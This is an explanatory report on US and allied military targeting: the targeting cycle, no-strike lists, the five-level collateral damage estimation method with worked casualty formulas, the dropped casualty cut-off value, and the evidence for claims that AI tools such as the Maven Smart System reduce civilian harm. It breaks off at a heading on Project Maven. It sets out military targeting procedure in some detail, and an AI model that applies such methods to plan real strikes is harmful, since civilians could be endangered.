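# AI in military targeting and the claim that it reduces civilian harm: US and allied practice and the evidence

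## How a strike is decided, and what it means to reduce collateral damage

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and decide whether to strike. It has always needed many people to go through the images, video and intercepted messages that show where an enemy is. In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven to try to have AI sort drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, now helps US headquarters around the world find and process targets. It is a decision-support system, which means it gathers data and suggests or ranks options but leaves the decision to a person. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, a US Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

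The US and its allies say their targeting procedures keep civilian deaths low, and US commanders now present AI as an aid to those procedures. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, said in a video, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported that US forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran.

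Cooper was talking about speed and human control. In the remarks that DefenseScoop quoted, he made no claim about civilian deaths. He came closer in a 26 May memo to his forces, which Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) described. He wrote that protecting civilians is "embedded in how we plan, how we target, and how we fight". Together, the two statements suggest that fewer civilians die because people make the decisions, have better information, and follow procedures that exist partly to spare civilians. The claim about better information has some support. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026) that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. If unwatched video contains a detail that would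 save a family, software that goes through all the video might find it.

### The legal duties

Three duties in the law of war shape the procedures. The first, distinction, requires attackers to aim only at military targets: enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite advantage. A school is normally protected from attack. If enemy troops move in, it becomes a military target, and if they leave, it may stop being one. So whether an attack is lawful can depend on how recent the attacker's information is.

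Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target when the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a single enemy lookout stands on the roof of a block of flats full of people, and the only bomb available would bring the building down. The lookout is a lawful target, but few lawyers would defend the attack. There is no formula for converting lives into military advantage, and under US doctrine a casualty estimate alone cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate.

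Feasible precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even when the attack would be proportionate. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) divides this duty into seven parts, including constant care for civilians, verification of the target and care in the choice of weapon. For example, if an enemy headquarters is in an office district and the attacker loses nothing by waiting, the attacker should bomb it at night, when the office workers have gone home.

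Allies have disagreed about what an attacker owes to someone whose status is in doubt. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the US denied that the law contains any presumption of civilian status. Its own law of war manual had taken the same position since 2015, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Pentagon reversed that position in July 2023, and its *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The same revision affirms that commanders may act on a good-faith reading of what they know at the time, so a strike that kills only civilians through an honest mistake can still be lawful.

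### One planned strike

The US military puts these duties into practice through the targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides into six phases. NATO uses much the same cycle. Suppose the target is a warehouse at the edge of a town where the enemy stores missiles.

1. **Objectives.** The commander of the joint force sets the aim, here to stop missile fire on a neighbouring country. The commander's guidance covers which targets come first, how staff must identify them and who may approve them.

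2. **Target development.** Intelligence analysts break the enemy's missile force into its parts (launchers, fuel stores, supply vehicles, control links) and look for those whose loss would matter most. They pick the warehouse and open an electronic folder on it, with imagery, coordinates, an account of what the building is for and legal notes. If the commander sees a high risk that they have misread the site, or that civilians use it too, other intelligence agencies can vet their work. Vetting is optional, because the Joint Chiefs judged that vetting every target would overload the agencies. A board then validates the target, checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force.

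3. **Capabilities analysis.** A weapons planner, or "weaponeer", works out which weapon, how many and what fuse would destroy the warehouse without waste. Trained staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that the weapon would do to civilians and civilian buildings nearby.

4. **Decision.** The commander approves, amends or rejects the list of targets, and units receive their orders. Where the expected harm exceeds a limit for the region, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

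5. **Execution.** The aircrew plan the mission and fly it. Before they attack, they and their controllers have to check that the warehouse still serves the enemy and that they have found the right place. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must call the attack off.

6. **Assessment.** Analysts judge the damage to the warehouse, the performance of the weapon and any collateral damage, and recommend a second strike or none.

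A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander throughout. In its reservations to the NATO doctrine, the US said its own doctrine requires review by intelligence, operations and legal staff. The commander still makes the decision.

The check in the fifth phase is called positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object or person to be attacked is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list ways to establish it, from visual recognition to electronic signals, but do not give a percentage that would count as certain enough. Even with this check, a pilot can be quite sure that the building below is the one in the folder while the folder is wrong about what the building is. The weapons planner, the lawyer and the commander mostly work from the same folder or a summary of it, so five people may check a strike without any of them checking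 what the building is.

In an appendix to their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs recommend automating the steps of targeting where possible, but in the same pages they warn staff against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

### When the target appears suddenly

Planned air missions run on a timetable of about 72 hours, according to CSET. A missile launcher that rolls out of a tunnel won't stay exposed that long, so US forces use dynamic targeting, a faster sequence inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Staff detect the launcher, confirm what and where it is, and keep it in view. Then, in the "target" step, they have to validate it, review the legality of striking it, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and get approval before it disappears again.

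All the legal duties still apply when a target appears suddenly, but staff know less about it. The doctrine allows them to attack a sudden target that they have described in less detail than a planned one, so long as they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Outside agencies have little chance to vet the target, and the steps may happen at the same time. A single aircraft with both a camera and bombs can go from detection to attack with much less coordination than usual. For the most urgent targets, such as weapons of mass destruction, the commander may also accept a higher risk to civilians in return for speed. The detailed rules are not public because the services restrict distribution of the manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022).

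Faster software could do the most good when strikes are planned in a hurry. A tool that searches old imagery in seconds could let staff do some of the checks they would otherwise skip. But staff can use the time they save either to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets, and only closer examination makes an individual strike safer.

### Bystanders and mistaken targets

Air strikes kill civilians in two ways. Some victims are bystanders, such as people living next door to a warehouse that the attacker correctly identified as a military target. Others are themselves the target, because the attacker mistook them for fighters or their house for a military post. Strictly, "collateral damage" means unintended harm from an attack on a military target, so it covers only the bystanders. "Civilian harm" covers both groups.

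Official usage is looser. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a paper for the US Joint Staff, Lewis wrote that collateral damage "includes civilian casualties", with no such restriction. The difference matters because a military could eliminate collateral damage in the strict sense and still harm civilians it mistook for legitimate targets. Misidentification accounted for about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch.

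The remedies also differ. A smaller or more accurate bomb spares the neighbours but does nothing for a family whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) makes this point about precision weapons in general. If anything, such a bomb kills the family more reliably. Bystander deaths also have several causes. *Mistakes in War* (2024) distinguishes civilians whom nobody detected from those who walked into the area after the weapon's release and those killed by secondary explosions. Better surveillance might save the undetected, but it can do little about a car that turns the corner ten seconds before impact.

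Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues studied more than 2,000 cases and, in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), traced civilian harm to four kinds of failure: poor communication, poor knowledge of where civilians are, false assumptions, and a failure to look for less harmful options. Often somebody knew a detail that would have stopped the attack, but it did not reach the people attacking. This finding supports the case for AI, since much of what these systems do is move information to the right person. But a fall in civilian deaths might also come from better radio discipline or training, without any help from AI.

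### Three meanings of "reduces collateral damage"

A claim that AI reduces collateral damage can mean fewer civilian deaths per strike, fewer deaths in total, or fewer deaths than the law would allow. People slide between the three, though each can be true while the others are false. The first two are tied together by simple arithmetic:

total deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

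Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes in a month and kills one civilian for every two strikes. It then adopts software that makes each strike safer for civilians and quicker to prepare.

| | Strikes | Average deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| After, break-even | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| After, at a higher tempo | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |

If an air force kills 50 civilians in 100 strikes, it averages 0.5 deaths per strike. If it then cuts the average to 0.2 but carries out 400 strikes, it kills 80 civilians. The average has fallen by 60 per cent, but the total has risen by 60 per cent. With the average cut by a factor of 2.5, the total falls only if the number of strikes grows by less than that factor. The average can also fall without any strike becoming safer. If the air force added 300 strikes on remote radar stations where no civilians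 live to its original 100, the average would drop from 0.5 to 0.125, but the number of civilians killed would still be 50.

Growth in the number of strikes is a realistic concern. Task & Purpose reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. If staff had misidentified one target in a hundred (again an invented figure), 20 strikes would have hit the wrong target.

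Defenders of the software can fairly reply that if the list of worthwhile targets is fixed, AI helps a military get through it sooner without making it longer, and a shorter war may spare civilians whom a long one would have killed. This argument depends on the list being fixed. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target" in Iran, but the ceasefire did not come until early April. Commanders and politicians decide how many strikes to order, and AI removes a limit that staff shortages used to place on that number.

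An older campaign shows how civilian harm can be low per strike but high in total. The US-led coalition against Islamic State called its air campaign in Iraq and Syria the most precise in history. By the time PBS published *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, the coalition had made 31,406 strikes and admitted to killing 1,139 civilians. That is about one civilian death for every 28 strikes, but more than a thousand deaths in total. Both figures depend on the coalition's own count, and Lewis and colleagues found that US assessments tend to be too low.

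"Fewer than the law would allow" is a different sort of claim, because the law forbids excessive harm but sets no number. A military that wants to do better than the law requires relies on policy. US doctrine once contained a casualty cut-off value for strikes, which the Pentagon dropped in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*. Policy can change quickly while the software stays the same. On 2 March 2026, twelve weeks before Cooper's memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the Iran operation. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, accused Hegseth in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) of deliberately weakening protections by replacing senior military lawyers and abolishing the teams that studied where civilians were. If civilian deaths rose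 in 2026, these decisions would be as plausible a cause as any algorithm.

Each reading requires different evidence. Showing fewer deaths per strike requires a reliable count of the dead and a comparison of strikes on similar targets, under similar rules, with and without AI. Showing fewer deaths in total also requires an estimate of how many strikes the military would have carried out without the software and how long the war would have lasted. Testing the legal reading requires the files from before each strike that record the harm and the advantage the commander expected, which militaries seldom publish. Even those files would reveal little about strikes on mistaken targets, because nobody forecast those deaths.

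The available evidence is more piecemeal. Written rules set out what staff must do, and researchers have checked some of the forecasts made under those rules against the results. Software tests measure how often a program recognises an object correctly, and experiments on people measure whether they notice the program's mistakes. Strike records come closest to providing the two terms of the calculation. Evidence about causes has to come from investigations of single strikes, including the one that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and from insiders who have described how their units worked in practice. Official audits examine whether the offices and staff meant to protect civilians were ever fully in place, which may matter as much.

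## No-strike lists and collateral damage estimates: the method and its accuracy

US staff follow one instruction for listing the places they may not attack and for estimating the harm a strike would do to civilians nearby. Its fullest public version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The government has also released the 2009 version, but not those of 2018, 2021 and 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites the latest version, dated 31 July 2024, in a footnote. The five-day course, for people who write the estimates, still has a lesson on the no-strike list and one on each of the five levels of the 2015 method. The framework therefore seems to have survived, though its numbers and thresholds may have changed.

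### How a place gets onto the no-strike list

US intelligence agencies keep a worldwide database of sites, each with a numerical code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a primary or secondary school. To produce the first draft of a no-strike list, staff at the command responsible for a region search the database for a core set of protected codes. The search will miss a hospital entered under the wrong code.

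The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected places into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, the offices of aid organisations, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II covers homes, markets, stadiums, power stations, banks and food stores. The core search consists mainly of Category I codes and leaves out housing. A block of flats has legal protection and counts in the estimate for any strike near it, but unless the command has added housing to its list, an analyst has to find the block in the imagery.

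Organisations ranging from allied armies to the State Department can nominate a place for the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs tell commands to expect information by fax, phone and e-mail, and in person. A good nomination gives coordinates, an outline of the building, the number of people in it and their working hours. Analysts supervised by the Defense Intelligence Agency then check for common errors, such as coordinates that mark only the centre of a city, two records for one building, or a wrong code. The regional commander approves the list and may add an unverified place if it seems to be in danger. According to the Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), staff updated the list and sent it out every day.

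Analysts cannot examine a whole country at once, so they look first around sites already on the target list. If they have no targets or search areas to guide them, they start with the capital and work down by city size to places with fewer than 20,000 people, which means they reach a village clinic last.

When a school loses its protection because the enemy stores weapons there, staff normally have to change its status before forces can attack it. The regional commander or a designated representative makes that decision, unless a higher authority has assigned it to someone else. Staff add a second, "hostile" code to the school's database entry, move the school from the no-strike list to the target list, and record the date and the reason. For a hospital, the Geneva Convention also requires a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Forces may skip the change of lists when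 intelligence confirms the military use and the strike cannot wait, or when troops are under fire from the building.

Restoring protection is less certain, because the Joint Chiefs recommend but do not require periodic reviews of places that have lost it. If a building shows no sign of returning to its old use after 12 months, commands should work towards deleting the no-strike record and keeping only the military one, although analysts are meant to keep the deleted entry under review. If a militia occupies a school for more than a year, the database may describe the building only as a militia post by the time the militia leaves. When the pupils return, their safety depends on somebody noticing that the building is a school again.

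For a collateral damage estimate, staff should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander agrees and nothing suggests that the area has changed. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs add that this limit implies no standard for refreshing database entries. An analyst can therefore have a month-old picture of a building and a ten-year-old description of its purpose, a weakness that became important after the strike on the school in Minab. When civilian buildings are inside a military base, staff must map each one separately and assume that it still serves its protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise. This rule helps only if somebody has already identified the building as a civilian one, such as a clinic or a school.

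### The five levels of the estimate

Staff must check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack to see whether the target itself is protected. An analyst prepares the collateral damage estimate to predict what the attack would do to everything around the target.

The estimate turns on a distance called the collateral effects radius, which is how far from the point of impact a weapon poses more than an agreed level of danger to people or buildings. It combines the reach of the blast or fragments with two errors: how far the weapon may miss the point it aims at, and how far the recorded position of the target may be wrong. Analysts combine the two errors like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

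total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

The bomb's error and the error in the target's coordinates are each given as the distance the error stays within 90 per cent of the time. If the bomb's error is 5 metres and the coordinate error is 12 metres, the total error is 13 metres. Perfect guidance would only reduce it to 12 metres. Once guidance is good, most further gains come from locating the target more accurately.

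The analyst uses the radius to draw a hazard area around the target. If the area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, where tighter conditions on the attack usually make the area smaller.

At level 1, the analyst checks whether the warehouse is a valid target and whether the force could safely use almost any weapon on it. The analyst can proceed only with confirmation that others have positively identified the warehouse and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. The analyst then outlines the building on an image and searches for protected places within a radius large enough for nearly every conventional US weapon. Other checks at this level cover human shields, toxic plumes, flooding, and whether the target is "dual-use", meaning that it serves civilians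 as well as the enemy. A dual-use target needs a full casualty estimate at level 5 even if nothing else is nearby.

If there are houses inside that first large area, the analyst moves to level 2 and checks whether limiting the attack to guided weapons would be enough. The analyst still does not need to know which bomb the aircraft will carry. Level 2 uses one radius for guided weapons with a single warhead and another for cluster weapons, each taken from the largest in its class, with some exceptions. The analyst skips this level for unguided bombs and artillery.

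At level 3 the analyst needs the weaponeer to specify the actual warhead and fuse, and measures the distance from each aimpoint to the nearest protected object. If the hazard radius for that warhead and fuse is no greater than the distance, the estimate is low for that combination and any with a smaller radius. Up to this level, the standard is less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. If an outdoor place such as a market is still inside the hazard area, the strike needs a casualty estimate at level 5.

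At level 4, the analyst now assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is collapse, and so needs to know how strong each neighbouring building is. If the analyst cannot tell what a building is made of, he or she uses the tables' average value for "unknown". The radius is now the distance at which blast would do less than 1 per cent structural damage. Bombs generally have to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The Joint Chiefs strongly discourage using unguided bombs and artillery at this level.

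A strike that still fails goes to level 5, where the analyst estimates how many civilians it would injure or kill. Only this level can end in a final "high" rating. In the 2015 version, an estimate was "5 high" if it exceeded the casualty limit for the operation at every time of day the analyst had considered. The secretary of defense or the president then had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that authority.

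### Ways to shrink the hazard area

Between levels, the analyst and the weaponeer look for a way to attack that endangers fewer people. The simplest is to use a smaller warhead, if it will still destroy the target. A delayed fuse lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, which contains the fragments but throws up debris from the crater. Setting the bomb to burst in the air spares nearby buildings from blast but exposes anyone outdoors to fragments. Most of the lethal effects travel forward from the point of impact, so an aircrew can approach on a line that does not point at the houses. The weaponeer can also move the aimpoint to the far side of the warehouse, or rely on another building to shield the neighbours.

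Commanders have sometimes taken further steps to limit collateral damage. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Defense Daily that when Iraqi forces placed missile launchers beside mosques, his aircraft attacked the launchers with 500-pound bombs filled with cement, which did their damage by impact alone.

The Joint Chiefs present the levels as a trade-off in which restrictions that lower the risk to civilians raise the risk to the mission and the aircrew. If the bomb is too small, a second attack may be needed. A pilot who finds an air-defence battery along the recommended line of approach may have to choose another approach or turn back.

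### A casualty estimate worked through

Suppose that a block of flats remains inside the hazard area around the warehouse after all these adjustments. The formula at level 5 is:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The numbers in this example are invented. The block of flats is 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, with four floors, so its total floor area is 20,000 square feet. About a quarter of it is inside the hazard area, so the affected area is 5,000 square feet. The command's table gives two people per 1,000 square feet of flats by day and six by night. The casualty factor for people indoors is 1.0 if any part of the building is inside the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building only touches the outer half. These flats are in the outer half, so their factor is 0.25.

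By day the result is 5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.5, and by night it is 5 × 6 × 0.25 = 7.5. The analyst adds up the results for all the affected buildings and rounds the total up, so the estimate for this strike is 3 casualties by day and 8 by night. If the limit for the operation is 5, the strike is "low" with the condition "Day attack only".

Suppose families who fled fighting elsewhere have moved in, and the flats now hold three times as many people as the table assumes.

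| | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Expected occupancy, outer half of the radius | 3 | 8 |
| Triple occupancy, outer half | 8 | 23 |
| Expected occupancy, inner half | 10 | 30 |
| Triple occupancy, inner half | 30 | 90 |

With the same bomb and building, the daytime figure rises from 3 to 8, which is over the limit, so the decision moves from a commander in the region to the secretary of defense. A small shift in the aimpoint can matter as much. If it brings one corner of the block into the inner half, the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0 and the estimate quadruples. The two-value factor is crude because real danger doesn't change so abruptly, but it keeps the calculation simple enough to do by hand, and students on the 2026 course may use a calculator in the practical examination.

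Occupancy is the hard part to estimate. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the density tables, which reflect what people in a region normally do by day and by night. Analysts can replace the standard figure if they have a better one from surveillance or a commander on the ground. But war disrupts normal habits, and sometimes the data are poor to begin with. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch peace organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures. He has since worked with a university on estimating occupancy from mobile phone data.

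The Joint Chiefs tried to make the method err on the side of caution. The density tables use standard maximum figures, the radius tables use rounded-up figures, and the values for guided bombs assume the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. If a block of flats is half empty, the estimate will be too high. But this caution gives little protection when a building holds several times as many people as anyone expected.

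### The casualty cut-off value

The limit of 5 in the example is what the US military called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that it grew out of the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Gersten ran the cell controlling an armed drone that watched Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, walk to his car. A Central Command lawyer forbade the shot because four other people stood near Omar and nobody could prove that they were bodyguards, and Omar got away. Some months later, Central Command settled on fixed numbers at a conference, partly so that a commander with an agreed limit of six could strike when four people were present without arguing with a lawyer.

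So the limit began partly as a permission. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. It also varied with the importance of the target. Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. To exceed it, an officer had to ask a superior. When Gersten woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to do what he thought best. Gersten says Austin gave that answer "100 times out of 100". If that is right, the limit mostly served to make officers consult a superior.

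The Pentagon removed the cut-off value in the version of the instruction that the Joint Targeting School (2021) dated to 9 April 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". Some who had fought under the limit agreed. Gersten thought a fixed number did not allow for the confusion and speed of combat. Deptula argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and led to more deaths by prolonging the war, because Islamic State used the extra time to commit atrocities.

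Two advocates for civilians defended the limit. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation that commanders might otherwise not have. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower limits lead to better outcomes, and that commanders far from the ground particularly need a check. That evidence is hard to interpret because the military relaxed its rules around the time the fighting moved into the crowded streets of Mosul, where civilian deaths would probably have risen under any limit. But Holewinski's point does not depend on that evidence. Requiring officers to seek approval can be useful even when it is nearly always granted, because an officer who has to justify a strike may abandon a poorly justified one before asking.

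Garlasco, although also an advocate for civilians, thought the cut-off value served little purpose. He told Defense Daily that nobody had checked the forecasts against the results, and he saw little use in modelling civilian deaths if commanders could not trust the numbers. He preferred the wider approach of civilian harm mitigation, which covers training, planning, investigation and compensation. Because later versions of the instruction are secret, outsiders cannot see what now makes an estimate "high" at level 5.

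### How allies use the method

The main US allies learn the same method for estimating collateral damage. The Joint Targeting School lists schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and a NATO centre in Britain, that teach from its material. In the chapters on the method, they may change only the lesson numbers and the welcome briefing.

France also has its own doctrine, in which its joint centre for military concepts and doctrine (CICDE, 2014) describes the estimate as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". Similarly, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2015 that officers should not use the method as the sole reason to delay or prevent an attack on a lawful target. In both countries, the estimate informs a commander, who may decide that other considerations outweigh it.

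Allies differ more in how they act on a collateral damage estimate than in how they produce it. In Afghanistan in 2009, according to the Joint Staff, the nationality of the aircraft determined whose rules of engagement applied. One country could therefore attack a house that another would refuse to strike with the same bomb and the same estimate.

When US analysts assessed the area around a target, they were supposed to resolve doubt in favor of protection, although the US reservation to NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine denied any legal presumption that people are civilians. The 2015 instruction required them to count every building unless it was clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof. If they could not tell whether human shields were there by choice, they had to treat the shields as protected. The 2009 briefing listed buildings of unknown function as a type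 of no-strike object. The dispute over the presumption therefore mattered most for the target itself, where a mistake does the most harm.

### How accurate the forecasts are

In its 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff said that "never before has a nation taken such measures" to make civilian casualties less likely, citing weapons tests, physics-based computer models and observations from combat. McNeal, an outside scholar, largely agreed, concluding in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that the process dramatically reduces collateral damage in planned operations when staff follow it, but that combat conditions do not always let them. Planned strikes also allow more time to watch the target, so even a very low casualty rate would not show how much the estimate contributed. The 10 per cent threshold built into the radius is a design standard for the risk to one person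 standing in a particular place if the weapon works as intended. It does not measure the share of strikes that hurt someone.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned officers not to treat the figures as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. The method assumes that weapons work and crews deliver them as planned. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Most of the weapons data assume rolling ground and soft soil, but fragments can be dangerous much farther out on flat, open ground. The level 4 tables cover blast, but when the Joint Chiefs wrote, researchers had not worked out the effects of the debris that blast throws, which troops had found to be a significant danger to civilians.

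The method also leaves out secondary explosions, because nobody can predict them consistently. This is a serious gap for the missile warehouse. The analyst can forecast what a 500-pound bomb would do to the flats next door, but the missiles inside may hold far more explosive than the bomb, and the commander has to judge that risk without a numerical estimate.

Some strikes get only a rough estimate or none. When a target appears suddenly, an aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a spoken "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as degraded and riskier. Tank guns need no formal estimate, and neither do cannon and rockets of up to 105 mm that aircraft fire directly at a target, on the reasoning that the danger comes more from where the rounds scatter than from the size of the explosion. The legal duties still apply to all these strikes.

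A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved several of these gaps. Two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building were firing at Iraqi troops within 65 metres. A US aircraft dropped one guided bomb of about 500 pounds with a delayed fuse. The snipers and more than 100 civilians died. By the Pentagon's account, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. According to documents that Defense Daily reviewed, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Staff made no informal estimate just before the strike, because the threat was urgent and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. The investigating officer wrote that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many people were inside.

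A smaller explosive charge might have helped. The targeting cell had low-collateral versions of the bomb but usually reserved them for strikes on Category I sites such as schools and hospitals. John Emery, a scholar of drone warfare, called the strike negligent and said staff had assumed away an obvious danger of urban fighting. The Pentagon's account puts more weight on the explosives, which nobody had expected. In either case, the targeting cell did not know the building was full of people and could not have learned it from a table of blast distances.

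To find out how often the forecasts are wrong, someone has to compare many of them with what happened, because one bad strike is not enough evidence. The Joint Staff's own civilian casualty study called for this comparison in 2010. A 2018 follow-up, co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA, found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to Defense Daily. This finding is consistent with the Joint Staff's claim to have used observations from combat. Such observations can improve the tables of weapon effects without anyone checking the final casualty figure, which also depends on occupancy and on guesses about where people will be.

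The comparison is simple. Suppose staff pull the files on 200 strikes for which they forecast no casualties, and find that 20 killed or injured civilians. They could then check whether those 20 had something in common, such as a type of building or a time of day, and correct the forecasts for it. Lewis said he already saw one pattern, in which strikes on buildings cause civilian casualties that nobody anticipated when approving the strike. He also pointed out that the correction could favour the military. If some forecasts are too high, commanders have been turning down strikes they could have made safely.

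When Defense Daily asked the Pentagon for such figures, a spokesman replied that casualties have so many causes that it is "generally not practical" to isolate how much a particular piece of estimation software reduces them. That is a fair objection to measuring whether the software saves lives, since researchers would have to know what would have happened without it. But they could check the accuracy of its forecasts with only the forecast and the result for each strike. Lewis rejected the Pentagon's view and said that differences between predicted and actual harm made the statistics necessary.

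Comparing forecasts with outcomes requires a count of casualties, and casualty totals are often disputed. According to Garlasco, the US stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015. He did not accept danger as an excuse, since he had investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the United Nations. A comparison would also cover only the strikes that went ahead. When a high forecast led a commander to cancel a strike, nobody can know whether the forecast was right, and those cases may be the method's main successes. The method may well save many lives, but the public evidence cannot show how many, or even whether its forecasts are usually too high or too low.

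### What a blast forecast cannot catch

Even perfectly calibrated estimates would not prevent the most common error, which is misidentifying the target. In a footnote to the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that, according to feedback from operations, this error causes most collateral damage incidents. CNA found a lower share in Afghanistan, about half, but it studied a single war and counted civilian casualties rather than incidents. Both figures predate the spread of AI in targeting.

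Unless the target is dual-use or holds human shields, the estimate counts only people in the places around it, because those inside are assumed to be the enemy. Suppose that analysts mistake an isolated farmhouse for a command post. The estimate leaves out the family inside, and no other buildings are within reach of any weapon's effects. The result is therefore "low" at level 1, the best possible, and the aircrew are free to use almost any bomb.

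A fuller forecast would need a second term:

expected civilian casualties = expected bystanders + (chance of misidentification × people in the target)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike is expected to cause 0.5 bystander casualties, that the target building holds ten people, and that there is a 5 per cent chance it is the wrong target. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0, twice what the official method would show. If a smaller bomb cuts the bystander figure by 80 per cent, to 0.1, the total falls by only 40 per cent, to 0.6. As a military gets better at sparing bystanders, mistaken targets account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

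Staff have no number to put in the second term, because "reasonable certainty" has no percentage attached to it. The Joint Chiefs have also moved the question of identification further from the analyst. In the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, the first question of the method was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID stands for positive identification. By 2015 it had become "Has PID of the target been established?" The Joint Chiefs explained that they had changed the wording because identification was not primarily the estimating analyst's job. This division of labour makes sense, since an expert on blast may not know how to identify a militia headquarters, but it means that the analyst relies on somebody else's answer.

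*Mistakes in War* groups the causes of civilian deaths under five headings, and the 2015 method deals fully with none of them.

| Cause of civilian deaths | How the 2015 method treats it |
|---|---|
| Staff misidentify the target | Accepts an identification that others have made |
| Nobody detects civilians who are present | Counts the usual occupants of known buildings, but no unexpected crowds or passers-by |
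| The strike sets off other explosives | Leaves it out |
| Civilians arrive after the weapon's release | Leaves it out |
| The commander misjudges proportionality | Provides a casualty figure and leaves the judgement to the commander |

This list partly reflects the method's success. If analysts reliably keep bombs away from occupied flats, few people die in the way the tables predict, and the remaining deaths come from whatever the tables omit. To reduce those deaths, staff need better information about what a building is and who is in it on the day of the strike.

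## Where AI enters targeting, and how it is meant to spare civilians

US staff now get much of their information about targets through one program, the Maven Smart System. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If AI is to catch a wrong entry in a target folder before a strike, it will probably have to do so in Maven.

### From Project Maven to a permanent programme

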